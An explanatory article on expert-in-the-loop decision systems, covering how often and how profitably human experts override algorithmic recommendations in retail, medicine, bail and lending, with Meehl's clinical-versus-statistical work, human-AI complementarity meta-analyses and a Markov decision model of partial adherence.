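# Expert-in-the-loop decision systems: how human overrides of algorithmic advice change results in operations, finance and healthcare

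## What an expert-in-the-loop decision system is

In an expert-in-the-loop decision system, an algorithm recommends an action and a human expert makes the final choice. Doctors use these systems to choose drugs and referrals, lenders to screen loan applications, and retailers to set stock levels and prices. The algorithm can be anything from a hand-written scoring rule to a large language model. The outcome, such as profit or a patient's health, depends both on how good the recommendation is and on what the expert does with it.

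George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a simple case at an American retailer of replacement car parts, where corporate buyers decide which parts hundreds of stores stock. The company built a forecasting tool that uses local car registrations, weather and each part's sales history. The tool flags slow sellers for removal to free shelf space. A buyer then reviews the list, drops some parts and keeps the others.

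Each flagged part on that list is a *recommendation*, meaning an action, price, quantity, score or diagnosis that an algorithm proposes. Keeping a flagged part is an *override*, a final decision that differs from the recommendation. *Discretion* is the right to override, and a buyer who drops every part on the list still has it. Companies usually grant discretion because the expert may have *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. Discretion can also make people more willing to use a tool. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found in an online experiment that keeping a human in the loop increased uptake of an algorithm's recommendations but reduced accuracy.

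The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that the expert overrides. For the car-parts buyers it was 71.24%, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), which takes the figure from a field experiment at the retailer. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products in their growth stage.

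The *adherence level* is the probability that the expert follows the recommendation. When there is one decision per recommendation, it equals one minus the override rate, or about 29% for these buyers. The *baseline policy* is what the expert would do without the algorithm. Here, it is how buyers used experience and intuition to clear shelves before the tool existed. The two are hard to separate because a buyer who would have dropped a part anyway looks the same in the records as one who took the tool's advice. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, designed an algorithm that estimates a person's adherence level as it runs. They had to assume that the baseline policy was known and fixed so that the algorithm could distinguish a recommended action from a habitual one.

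### Forms of discretion

Expert-in-the-loop systems give the expert discretion in several forms, which differ mainly in what happens if the expert does nothing.

| Form | What the expert does | If the expert does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to act on | Carries out the recommended action, or a different one | The recommended action does not happen |
| Default | Steps in to stop the action | The action goes ahead |
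| Adjustable score | Leaves the number alone or changes it | The number usually stands |
| Approval | Says yes or no | The recommendation waits |

The car-parts list is closest to approval, since the tool proposes parts and the buyer can reject them. Real systems often mix the forms. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on retail demand forecasts, uses a different classification of automation, adjustable automation and augmentation. Adjustable automation roughly matches the adjustable score.

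The last column of the table helps explain why override rates differ so much, as two clinical trials illustrate. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested default referrals in cancer clinics in and around Tennessee between 2022 and 2023. A rule-based algorithm scored patients' records against guideline risk factors to identify those who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and improve quality of life. The clinician then received a message explaining the referral, and unless they opted out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient to offer a visit. Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients, about 10%.

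Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs to primary care physicians for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert ran in 2021 and 2022 and appeared when the physician opened the patient's chart. It was a "hard stop", meaning the physician had to accept it, defer it to the next visit, or override it and give a reason. Accepting it only put the order in a cart, where it still needed a signature. The alert fired 1,243 times. Physicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time.

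The form alone cannot account for that gap, because starting a drug is a bigger step than letting a nurse offer a consultation, and the cancer patients could still say no. But one would expect the difference in form to push the results in this direction. In the cancer clinics, silence counted as agreement, so a clinician too busy to read the message followed the recommendation. The same clinician facing the kidney alert would have looked for the quickest way to close it. Deferral was the only option that required no explanation, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some physicians used it as a workaround. One physician typed a request, in capitals, to eliminate an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT".

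The kidney trial also shows that a click on "override" is not always an override in the sense defined above. Physicians who saw the alerts signed orders in line with the recommendation more often than physicians giving usual care (49.9% against 34.6%), even though they signed few of them inside the alert. Some apparently closed the window and then ordered the drug another way, so their final decision matched the recommendation even if the log recorded an override.

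How often a system interrupts people also matters. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. For medication alerts, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives override rates above 90% in some settings and explains that after enough false alarms, clinicians override out of habit and dismiss the true alarms too. By contrast, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba departed from an algorithm's packing instructions for only 5.8% of packages. An override rate alone therefore reveals little about the quality of the algorithm or the expert.

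When a decision is an adjustable number, people can follow advice partway. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment, run in spring 2024, in which participants chose pension portfolios and received advice from an AI system. Nearly a fifth did not revise their portfolios at all. The others moved only partway toward the advice and also made unrelated changes. Counting everyone who stopped short as having overridden the advice would fit the definition, but it would hide the movement toward the advice. For quantities, it is therefore necessary to measure how far decisions depart from the advice as well as count the overrides.

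People who choose to use an algorithm may still override its advice. In the pricing experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), when participants could take price recommendations from an algorithm, they readily adopted it but often overrode it.

### "Unexpected" decisions and their neighbors

Faros and colleagues write of "unexpected decisions" that affect how expert-in-the-loop systems perform. They mean decisions that the system's designer did not model. Such decisions can be good or bad, and they need not surprise anyone. For example, everyone in the office may expect a buyer to keep the same slow-selling part every year. The decision is still unexpected if the tool's designer assumed that buyers would drop whatever the tool flagged. It stops being unexpected once the designer builds the buyer's habit into the system.

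An expert can be right to override an algorithm. Alibaba's packing algorithm did not account for goods that fold or compress, and workers fit some orders into smaller boxes than it prescribed. In the kidney trial, one physician explained an override with "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the patient had already had dangerous swelling on ACE inhibitors. Other overrides are less defensible. Alibaba's packers sometimes chose a larger box than prescribed, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report Sun and colleagues' explanation that this saved the packer effort at the company's expense. In an interview published by ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes loan evaluators whose overrides helped when they responded to a visible inconsistency in the model's reasoning, and hurt when they disagreed too much.

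*Over-reliance* is the opposite failure, in which an expert follows a recommendation they had reason to reject. The override rate doesn't count these cases, so a low rate can mean that the algorithm is excellent or that the expert has stopped checking its recommendations. Adherence can also be accidental. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a physician seems to have signed the recommended order by mistake. One patient noticed that a visit summary listed a blood-pressure drug they had never taken.

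An override is a decision that departs from an algorithm's recommendation, so a mistake made without a recommendation is not an override. For example, a buyer who clears out the wrong part without a list of recommendations has made an error under the baseline policy. This distinction matters when deciding whether to blame the tool for buyers' mistakes. If buyers misjudge slow sellers equally often with and without the tool, it has neither improved their judgment nor made it worse.

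Whether patients or clients follow a professional's advice is a separate question from whether experts follow an algorithm's, although medicine uses the word "adherence" for the former too. The World Health Organization defines adherence as the extent to which a person's behavior matches recommendations agreed with a health-care provider, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite its estimate that long-term adherence in chronic illness is as low as 50%. In the palliative care trial, clinicians overrode the recommendation for 31 patients by opting out. Of the remaining 265 patients, 99 did not agree to a visit, but these were not overrides because the clinicians had let the recommendation stand. Counting both groups as overrides would raise the reported rate from 10% to 44%. The pension experiment is a borderline case because the person who received the algorithm's advice was also the client.

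### From Meehl to partly followed advice

People were asking when an expert should depart from a formula before there were computers in the clinic. The question still takes the form that Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave it in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl asked whether a clinician or a statistical rule predicts more accurately when both have the same data and there are few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or a student will do well. The statistical rule used past rates, while clinical judgment meant whatever informal reasoning the specialist did. Meehl kept the question narrow deliberately, as Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, and he thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

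Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counts. According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the statistical predictions were about equal or superior in all but one. In one study, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 university freshmen by putting each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counselors who had those numbers, several further tests and an interview with each student did no better. Later reviews agree. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average, and Recht notes that clinicians did substantially better in fewer than 6% of the 136 comparisons.

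Recht argues that this result follows almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. Take all the people whose recorded data are identical, and let *q* be the fraction of them who reoffend. Score a forecast *p* by the squared gap between it and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average penalty over the group is then

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Nobody can reduce the first term using the recorded data alone, and the second is zero when the forecast equals the past rate. If that rate is 30%, a clinician who reads two identical files and forecasts 10% for one person and 60% for the other should expect a higher penalty on both than from forecasting 30%, unless the clinician knows something that isn't in the files.

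Sometimes the clinician does. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but this Friday has a broken leg. Meehl accepted that clinicians could spot such cases, but replied that one should count how often they are right when they call a case different, and ignore them if their record is worse than the table's. In his words, "always the actuary will have the final word". The same count can test the overrides of experts who have seen a recommendation.

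Most of Meehl's studies compared two predictors, neither of which advised the other. A study by Melton, which the book describes, was closer to the modern arrangement. Fourteen counselors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. When they knew the formula's prediction, their own predictions tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was only of borderline significance. But the weaker counselors predicted as well as the good ones once they could use the statistical table.

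Operations researchers took up the problem decades later, when companies had automated much of their ordering and found that staff kept changing the orders. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined 19,417 combinations of product and store in a supermarket chain and found that store managers consistently modified the system's advice. The researchers recognized that managers' incentives might differ from the system's objectives, or that managers might see that its orders were poor, and they used the managers' behavior to devise a better system. In 2026, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* cited a growing operations literature on algorithmic advice that people follow only in part.

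Grand-Clément and Pauphilet observe that most recommendation algorithms are calculated on the assumption of perfect compliance. This assumption is convenient because, if the expert will do whatever the algorithm recommends, the best advice is the best decision, and the designer needs a model of the warehouse or the disease but not of the expert. Designers also tend to assume that people will adopt a policy once they see that it performs better. Researchers who study simpler or more interpretable recommendations often assume that people will fully comply with a recommendation if it is clearer.

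Without the assumption, the designer has to know the baseline policy and how often the expert reverts to it. The problem can also be hard to solve mathematically. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can solve the simplest version, with one fixed adherence level, by standard methods. But if the expert will change established practice in only a limited number of situations, even closely approximating the worst-case result of a given recommendation is computationally intractable in general. The designer may also lack data. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, let the human's action vary with both the recommendation and the circumstances, and learn from stored records of what people did under each recommendation. The designer of a new system has no such records, because they accumulate only once people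 have begun to receive recommendations.

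## What counts as an override helping or harming

An override helps if it leads to a better outcome than the recommendation would have produced in the same case. One helpful override does not show that a company should let its experts override recommendations. An expert can also decide better with an algorithm than without it but still do worse than the algorithm alone. Three quantities help distinguish these claims.

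Suppose a lender's algorithm recommends approving or declining each of $n$ loan applications, and a loan officer makes the final decisions. For application $i$, let $r_i$ be the recommendation, $d_i$ the officer's decision, and $Y_i(a)$ the profit that would follow from action $a$. If the officer overrides $m$ of the recommendations, the *override rate* is

$$\rho = \frac{m}{n}$$

The *value of an override* is the outcome after it minus the outcome that the recommendation would have produced. Its average over the $m$ overrides is

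$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,d_i \neq r_i}\left[Y_i(d_i) - Y_i(r_i)\right]$$

The *system effect of discretion* is the average outcome when the officer may override minus the average outcome when recommendations are binding. It covers all $n$ applications:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(d_i) - Y_i(r_i)\right]$$

Wherever the officer follows the recommendation, $d_i = r_i$ and the term is zero. Only the overrides contribute to the sum, so

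$$\Delta = \rho\,\bar{v}$$

Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 applications and overrides the algorithm's recommendation on 100 of them. Thirty overrides gain 500 dollars each, perhaps by approving a sound borrower whom the algorithm would have declined. The other 70 lose 500 dollars each. The gains total 15,000 dollars and the losses 35,000, so the average override loses 200 dollars. At an override rate of 10%, overrides lose the lender 20 dollars per application. The lender would have done better to make the recommendations binding, even though the officer was right 30 times.

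Counting how often the officer was right isn't enough to judge whether the overrides helped, though. If the 30 good overrides had gained 1,500 dollars each, the officer would still have been wrong 70% of the time, but the average override would have gained 100 dollars and the system 10 dollars per application. In the original example, a rule that could let through only the 30 good overrides would have earned the lender 15 dollars per application.

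The identity assumes that each outcome depends only on the action taken in that case. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) make a similar assumption in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which analyzes a trial with bail judges. They note that it could fail if a judge told an arrestee what the algorithm recommended and this changed how the arrestee behaved. The identity also fails when one decision changes the conditions for the next, as when unsold stock carries over to the following week.

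The arithmetic still works for any batch of independent cases, but its inputs can change with repeated use as experts learn to trust the algorithm or ignore it. A system effect measured in an expert's first month with a tool may therefore be a poor guide to the effect in the sixth. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behavior.

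A high override rate alone proves no harm, because the rate only multiplies the average value, which can be positive or negative. The car-parts buyers overrode 71% of recommendations and lowered profitability. The judges studied by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in Dane County, Wisconsin, also overrode often, but with a better result. A fixed formula scored each arrestee's risk from age and criminal history, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in 232 of 948 cases, or 24%. Yet the formula alone would have misclassified more people than these judges did, both on missed court dates and on new violent crime. (Misclassifying here means demanding bail from someone who would have caused no trouble if released, or releasing someone who would.)

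That result also implies that the judges were right in more than half of their overrides on those two measures. The judges and the formula agreed wherever there was no override, so the whole difference in errors comes from the overrides, and in a yes-or-no decision exactly one side of a disagreement is right.

### Better than the algorithm, the expert, or both

The system effect compares the human-algorithm team with the algorithm alone. Many studies instead compare the team with the human alone, which shows whether the algorithm improves on the baseline policy. Others compare it with whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give each comparison a name. Writing $T$, $H$ and $A$ for the average performance of the team, the human and the algorithm, they speak of "AI augmentation" when $T > A$, "human augmentation"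 when $T > H$, and "human-AI synergy" when

$$T > \max(H, A)$$

Synergy in this sense, also called *complementarity*, means that the human and the algorithm together do better than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe three experiments that show how much the comparisons can differ.

| Task | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Team | Team minus algorithm | Team minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
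| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points | +14 points |
| Identifying birds (accuracy) | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points | +9 points |
| Summarizing posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |

In the hotel review task, people were more accurate with the algorithm's advice than without it, so the tool helps someone who has to make the decisions personally. But a website that could let the algorithm decide would lose four points of accuracy by letting people override it, and a report that gave only the human and team scores would hide that loss. In the summary task, people's edits improved the algorithm's drafts, but people who wrote from scratch did better still. So a team can fall short of complementarity even though its overrides help.

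Over-reliance also doesn't show up in the comparison with the algorithm alone, because an expert who follows a bad recommendation adds zero to the system effect. It shows up in the comparison with the human alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed a 2021 dataset in which 1,621 people answered questions, some with AI advice that included explanations but that they could not reply to. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

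The argument for complementarity as a standard is that if a team doesn't beat both the person and the AI, one could use the better of the two and avoid the trouble of combining them. The standard is demanding but coarse. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of an interaction, relative to a particular task and dataset, so a "yes" doesn't show how large the gain is and may not apply to new cases. Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed data in which teams had on average beaten both people and AI. When they treated the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, the result held for two sentiment classification tasks but not for logic questions from a law school admission test.

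Complementarity is also the wrong test for some decisions. If the law requires a human to decide, the algorithm alone is not an option, and the relevant test is whether the human does better with the algorithm than without it. A company considering whether to make recommendations binding needs to compare the results of letting people override the algorithm with those of the algorithm alone.

### What the meta-analyses found

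Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how the human alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings are directly relevant to expert-in-the-loop systems. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

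On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than humans alone by 0.64. The comparison with the AI alone is the closest to the system effect of discretion. Teams scored 0.30 higher than the AI, but the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference.

These averages combine opposite results. When the human was better alone, the team outperformed both the human and the AI by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the algorithm, which would fit the results for birds and hotel reviews. If they are right, people tend to make their worst overrides on the tasks that the algorithm does well.

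The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, teams fell short of the better performer by 0.27. In creation tasks such as writing, teams beat the better performer by 0.19, but this could be chance because there were only 34 results. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

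Despite the negative average, complementarity occurred in 140 of the 315 results from decision tasks scored by accuracy, meaning that the team beat both the human alone and the algorithm alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Most researchers used their own platforms and tasks, and participants ranged from doctors to crowdworkers. The analysis leaves out tasks that neither the human nor the algorithm can do alone, and it can't show what would happen in a bank or a hospital.

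The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built AI agents that search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and update the results as new papers appear. Their October 26, 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of humans or AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced that shortfall to 0.20.

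That second figure is based on limited evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone. Most experiments on generative AI therefore cannot show whether people improve on the AI's answer or make it worse. The analysis also excludes preprints, which probably leaves the newest models underrepresented. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, although a second AI agent rechecked the numbers extracted from another 30 and found no errors. In the earlier analysis, the average shortfall shrank from 0.56 in 2020 to nothing detectable in 2023, which suggested progress, but the generative-AI results give no sign that this continued.

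Reviews of clinical studies reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 52 studies and found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance but the teams rarely achieve full complementarity. For language models, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy, and their pooled estimate was compatible with anything from a large loss to a very large gain.

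There are clear exceptions. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 71%. Together they did better than GPT-4o alone, and people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. One possible reason is that people could question the model and check its reasoning, which they cannot do with fixed advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone, because humans and machines made different errors that partly canceled out.

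### Hard cases

All of these comparisons assume an agreed measure of a good outcome, and real overrides often improve one measure while worsening another. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation of cash bail spares that person a payment or time in jail, but accepts a higher risk of a missed court date. Suppose a judge does this 100 times, and 80 of the people would return to court while 20 would not. If a missed date is $c$ times as bad as a needless demand for bail, the net benefit of the overrides is

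$$80 - 20c$$

The overrides help if $c$ is below 4 and harm if it is above. A plain error rate sets $c$ to 1, which is a value judgment even if unintended. Vaccaro and colleagues recommended in 2024 that researchers build the consequences of different errors into their measures. They noted that a less accurate human may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes. When people cannot agree on the weights, reporting both effects is better than combining them into a single verdict.

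In medicine, the available measure may not be the one that matters most. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers usually assessed short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. An override that worsens measured task performance could still be harmless or beneficial to the patient.

An override can also serve a goal that the algorithm was not given. Suppose the lender has promised to support new businesses in a poor district, but its algorithm considers only expected profit. If an officer overrides the algorithm to approve a risky loan there, the override is harmful when judged by expected profit, but it may help the lender keep its promise. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists ethical judgment and accountability among the things humans contribute to human–AI teams, since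 an AI system has no values of its own and cannot bear responsibility.

The formulas work for any outcome $Y$, so the lender could add the promised benefit to profit. If it can't put a number on that benefit, it can still use the average loss on these overrides to estimate the cost of keeping the promise. But the goal must be the lender's, or that of someone else whose interests the system should serve. The Alibaba packers who chose larger boxes to save themselves effort were also pursuing a goal that wasn't built into the algorithm. It helps to decide which goals count before looking at the overrides, because an expert can find a worthy purpose for almost any override afterward.

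Finally, an override may be sensible when the expert makes it and still turn out badly. Suppose the algorithm recommends declining an applicant, but the officer knows that the applicant has just signed a permanent job contract, and reasonably puts the chance of repayment at 90%. If approval gains 500 dollars when the borrower repays and loses 500 otherwise, while declining yields nothing, the override's expected value is

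$$0.9 \times 500 - 0.1 \times 500 = 400$$

One such borrower in ten will default anyway, and the override is then worth −500 dollars even though the officer decided well. The expected value is therefore a fairer measure of the officer's reasoning in a single case. But to decide whether to allow overrides at all, the lender needs the average of actual outcomes, because officers can be confident and wrong.

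Over many cases, good and bad luck tend to even out. If each of the 100 overrides in the earlier example had been equally likely to gain or lose, the probability of 70 or more losses would be about 4 in 100,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation for that record. This calculation assumes that the loans succeed or fail independently. If most of the 70 borrowers worked at the same factory and it closed, the losses would be closer to one piece of bad luck than to 70 mistakes.

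## How occasional overrides can leave a system worse than the expert alone

An expert who follows good advice most of the time can do worse than one who gets no advice. This requires a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the expert faces next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (*Management Science*, January 2026) show how this happens with a mathematical model.

With separate cases, such as unrelated loan applications, random overrides can't do this kind of damage. Suppose the expert follows the algorithm on a random share $\theta$ of cases and acts on habit in the rest. If the algorithm alone averages $A$ and the expert alone averages $H$, the team averages

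$$T = \theta A + (1-\theta)H$$

which always lies between the two. A doctor who treats one patient over several months is in a different position, because an override in March changes the patient who comes back in April.

### Mixing two policies

The standard mathematical model of such a chain is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state, such as a patient's condition. The decision maker picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* assigns an action to each state. The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\lambda^t$. The discount factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

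The expert in the model has a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and the algorithm recommends a policy $\pi_{\text{alg}}$. With adherence level $\theta$, what actually happens is the *effective policy*

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

At an adherence level of 90%, the expert takes the recommended action with probability 0.9 and the habitual one otherwise, independently at each step. The formula does not include the expert's reasons for overriding.

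The effective policy is a mixture of two policies, but its return can fall outside the range between theirs when cases are not separate. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a small example.

### A five-state example

The process starts in State 1, and the only decision at each step is which state to move to next. States 4 and 5 are final, so whoever reaches one stays there and collects the same reward forever.

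| State | Reward per step | Expert's habit | Algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0 | Go to 3 | Go to 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | Go to 5 | Go to 4 |
| 3 | 0 | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 4 (final) | 1 | – | – |
| 5 (final) | 0 | – | – |

In a medical example, State 2 could be a new treatment that the doctor isn't used to prescribing, State 4 lasting good health, and State 5 lasting illness.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the expert alone moves from State 1 to State 3 to State 4 and earns 1 per step after the first two steps, for a total return of 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.50. The algorithm's route through State 2 reaches State 4 just as fast and earns an additional 0.1, worth 0.05 after discounting. If the expert always follows the algorithm, the return is 0.55.

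Now let the expert follow each recommendation with probability $\theta$. There are two ways to reach State 4: follow the advice twice, or override it twice. An expert who does one of each ends up in State 5. The return is therefore

$$R(\theta) = 0.5\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right] + 0.05\,\theta = 0.5 + \theta(\theta - 0.95)$$

At 90% adherence, 18% of cases end in State 5 and the return is 0.455, 9% less than the expert earns alone. At 50% adherence, half the cases end there and the return is 0.275. The last term in the formula gives a break-even point of 95% adherence, below which the expert would do better without the tool.

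One reason is that the algorithm sends the expert to State 2 on the assumption that the expert will then go on to State 4. But the expert tends to make a bad choice in State 2, which did no harm before the algorithm was introduced because the expert never went there.

There is a second leak, and it is the algorithm's own fault. When the expert overrides the first recommendation and goes to State 3, the next recommendation is to go to State 5. This advice is terrible, but it doesn't affect the return under full adherence, because an expert who always complies never sees State 3. The policy therefore still counts as optimal. A designer who asked for the best action in every state, including those that should never come up, would recommend going from 3 to 4. With that repair the return becomes

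$$0.5 + 0.5\,\theta(\theta - 0.9)$$

and the break-even point falls to 90%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give both thresholds, and they are consistent once one notices that 0.95 belongs to the advice in the table and 0.9 to the repaired advice. At 90% adherence the repair removes the entire loss. At 50% it raises the return from 0.275 to 0.4, still well short of 0.5. So of the 0.225 lost at 50% adherence, 0.125 comes from bad advice in State 3 and the other 0.1 from the expert's bad habit in State 2.

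The example also depends on the same person switching back and forth within one case. Suppose instead that 90% of doctors always follow the algorithm and 10% never do. The override rate is again 10%, but the average return is

$$0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.545$$

which is better than the expert alone. An average override rate can't distinguish these two situations. Anyone who wants to know whether a hospital is at risk of this problem would need to see whether overrides are scattered along each patient's treatment or concentrated in a few doctors.

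### When the mixture beats both

Suppose State 5 in the example pays 2 per step instead of 0, and nothing else changes. The expert alone still earns 0.50 and the algorithm alone 0.55, since neither reaches State 5. But cases that mix one recommendation with one override now end in the best state, and the return is $0.5 + \theta(1.05 - \theta)$, or 0.775 at 50% adherence. The mixture beats both the expert and the algorithm at any adherence between 5% and 100%.

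| Adherence level | State 5 pays 0 | State 5 pays 0, advice repaired | State 5 pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (expert alone) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.775 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.635 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.595 |
| 100% (algorithm alone) | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

This complementarity is accidental, because the expert isn't overriding in response to something the algorithm missed. The expert chooses well in State 2 but doesn't normally go there, and random switching sometimes combines the algorithm's move to State 2 with the expert's good choice there. An algorithm that recommended the best route, from 1 to 2 to 5, would earn 1.05 if the expert followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that complementarity can't arise in their model if either policy is optimal, because no mixture can beat the best policy. They suggest that richer models, in which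 the human and the algorithm each see only part of the situation, could produce more interesting kinds of complementarity.

### How large the loss can get

The loss from following an algorithm only some of the time can be arbitrarily large, according to a theorem in the paper. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 100% and any amount $M$, there is a decision problem in which the expert alone earns at least $M$ more than the expert with the algorithm, even though the algorithm's policy is optimal when followed fully.

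The proof uses the same five states and lets the discount factor approach 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. For a general discount factor, the loss relative to the expert alone is

$$2\theta(1-\theta)\,\frac{\lambda^2}{1-\lambda} - 0.1\,\lambda\theta$$

The first term is the probability of landing in State 5 multiplied by what State 4 would have been worth. It grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1, while the second term, the bonus for passing through State 2, stays below 0.1. The repaired advice halves the first term, so the theorem still holds.

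The loss can grow arbitrarily large, but the expert's own return grows just as fast. At 99% adherence and a discount factor of 0.999, the loss is about 19.7, but the expert alone earns 998, so the tool reduces the return by 2%. In this example, the loss never exceeds half of what the expert earns alone, whatever the discount factor. A larger proportional loss requires a worse trap. If State 5 gives a reward of −10 per step instead of 0, the return falls from 0.5 to −0.445 even at a discount factor of 0.5 and 90% adherence.

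The theorem also shows only that a bad case exists for each adherence level, not that bad cases are common. A bad case requires that the expert's action affect later states, that the expert handle some state badly, and that the recommended policy lead there. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if actions don't affect later states, as with patients who arrive independently and need one decision each, the best recommendation is the same at every adherence level. If the expert's habits are already optimal from some state onward, the designer can secure the optimal value from that state by recommending what the expert would do anyway.

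Finally, the overrides can't be too rare. Every problem has a threshold below 100% adherence, and when adherence is above it, the ordinary recommendation remains the best one. But this threshold can be very close to 100%, and in the five-state example it approaches 100% as the discount factor approaches 1.

### Choosing advice with overrides in mind

The remedy inside the model is to stop looking for the best decisions and look for the best advice, meaning the recommendation that leads to the highest return once the expected overrides have happened. Let $b$ be the expert's habitual action in state $s$, let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for action $a$, and let $P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving to state $s'$. The value of being in state $s$ under the best advice is then

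$$v(s) = \theta \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big] + (1-\theta)\Big[r(s,b) + \lambda \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\,v(s')\Big]$$

The designer recommends the best action, which the expert takes with probability $\theta$; with probability $1-\theta$, the expert falls back on habit regardless of the advice. Ordinary planning is the special case $\theta = 1$. Overrides lower $v(s')$ for states that the expert handles badly, which makes recommendations that lead to those states less attractive.

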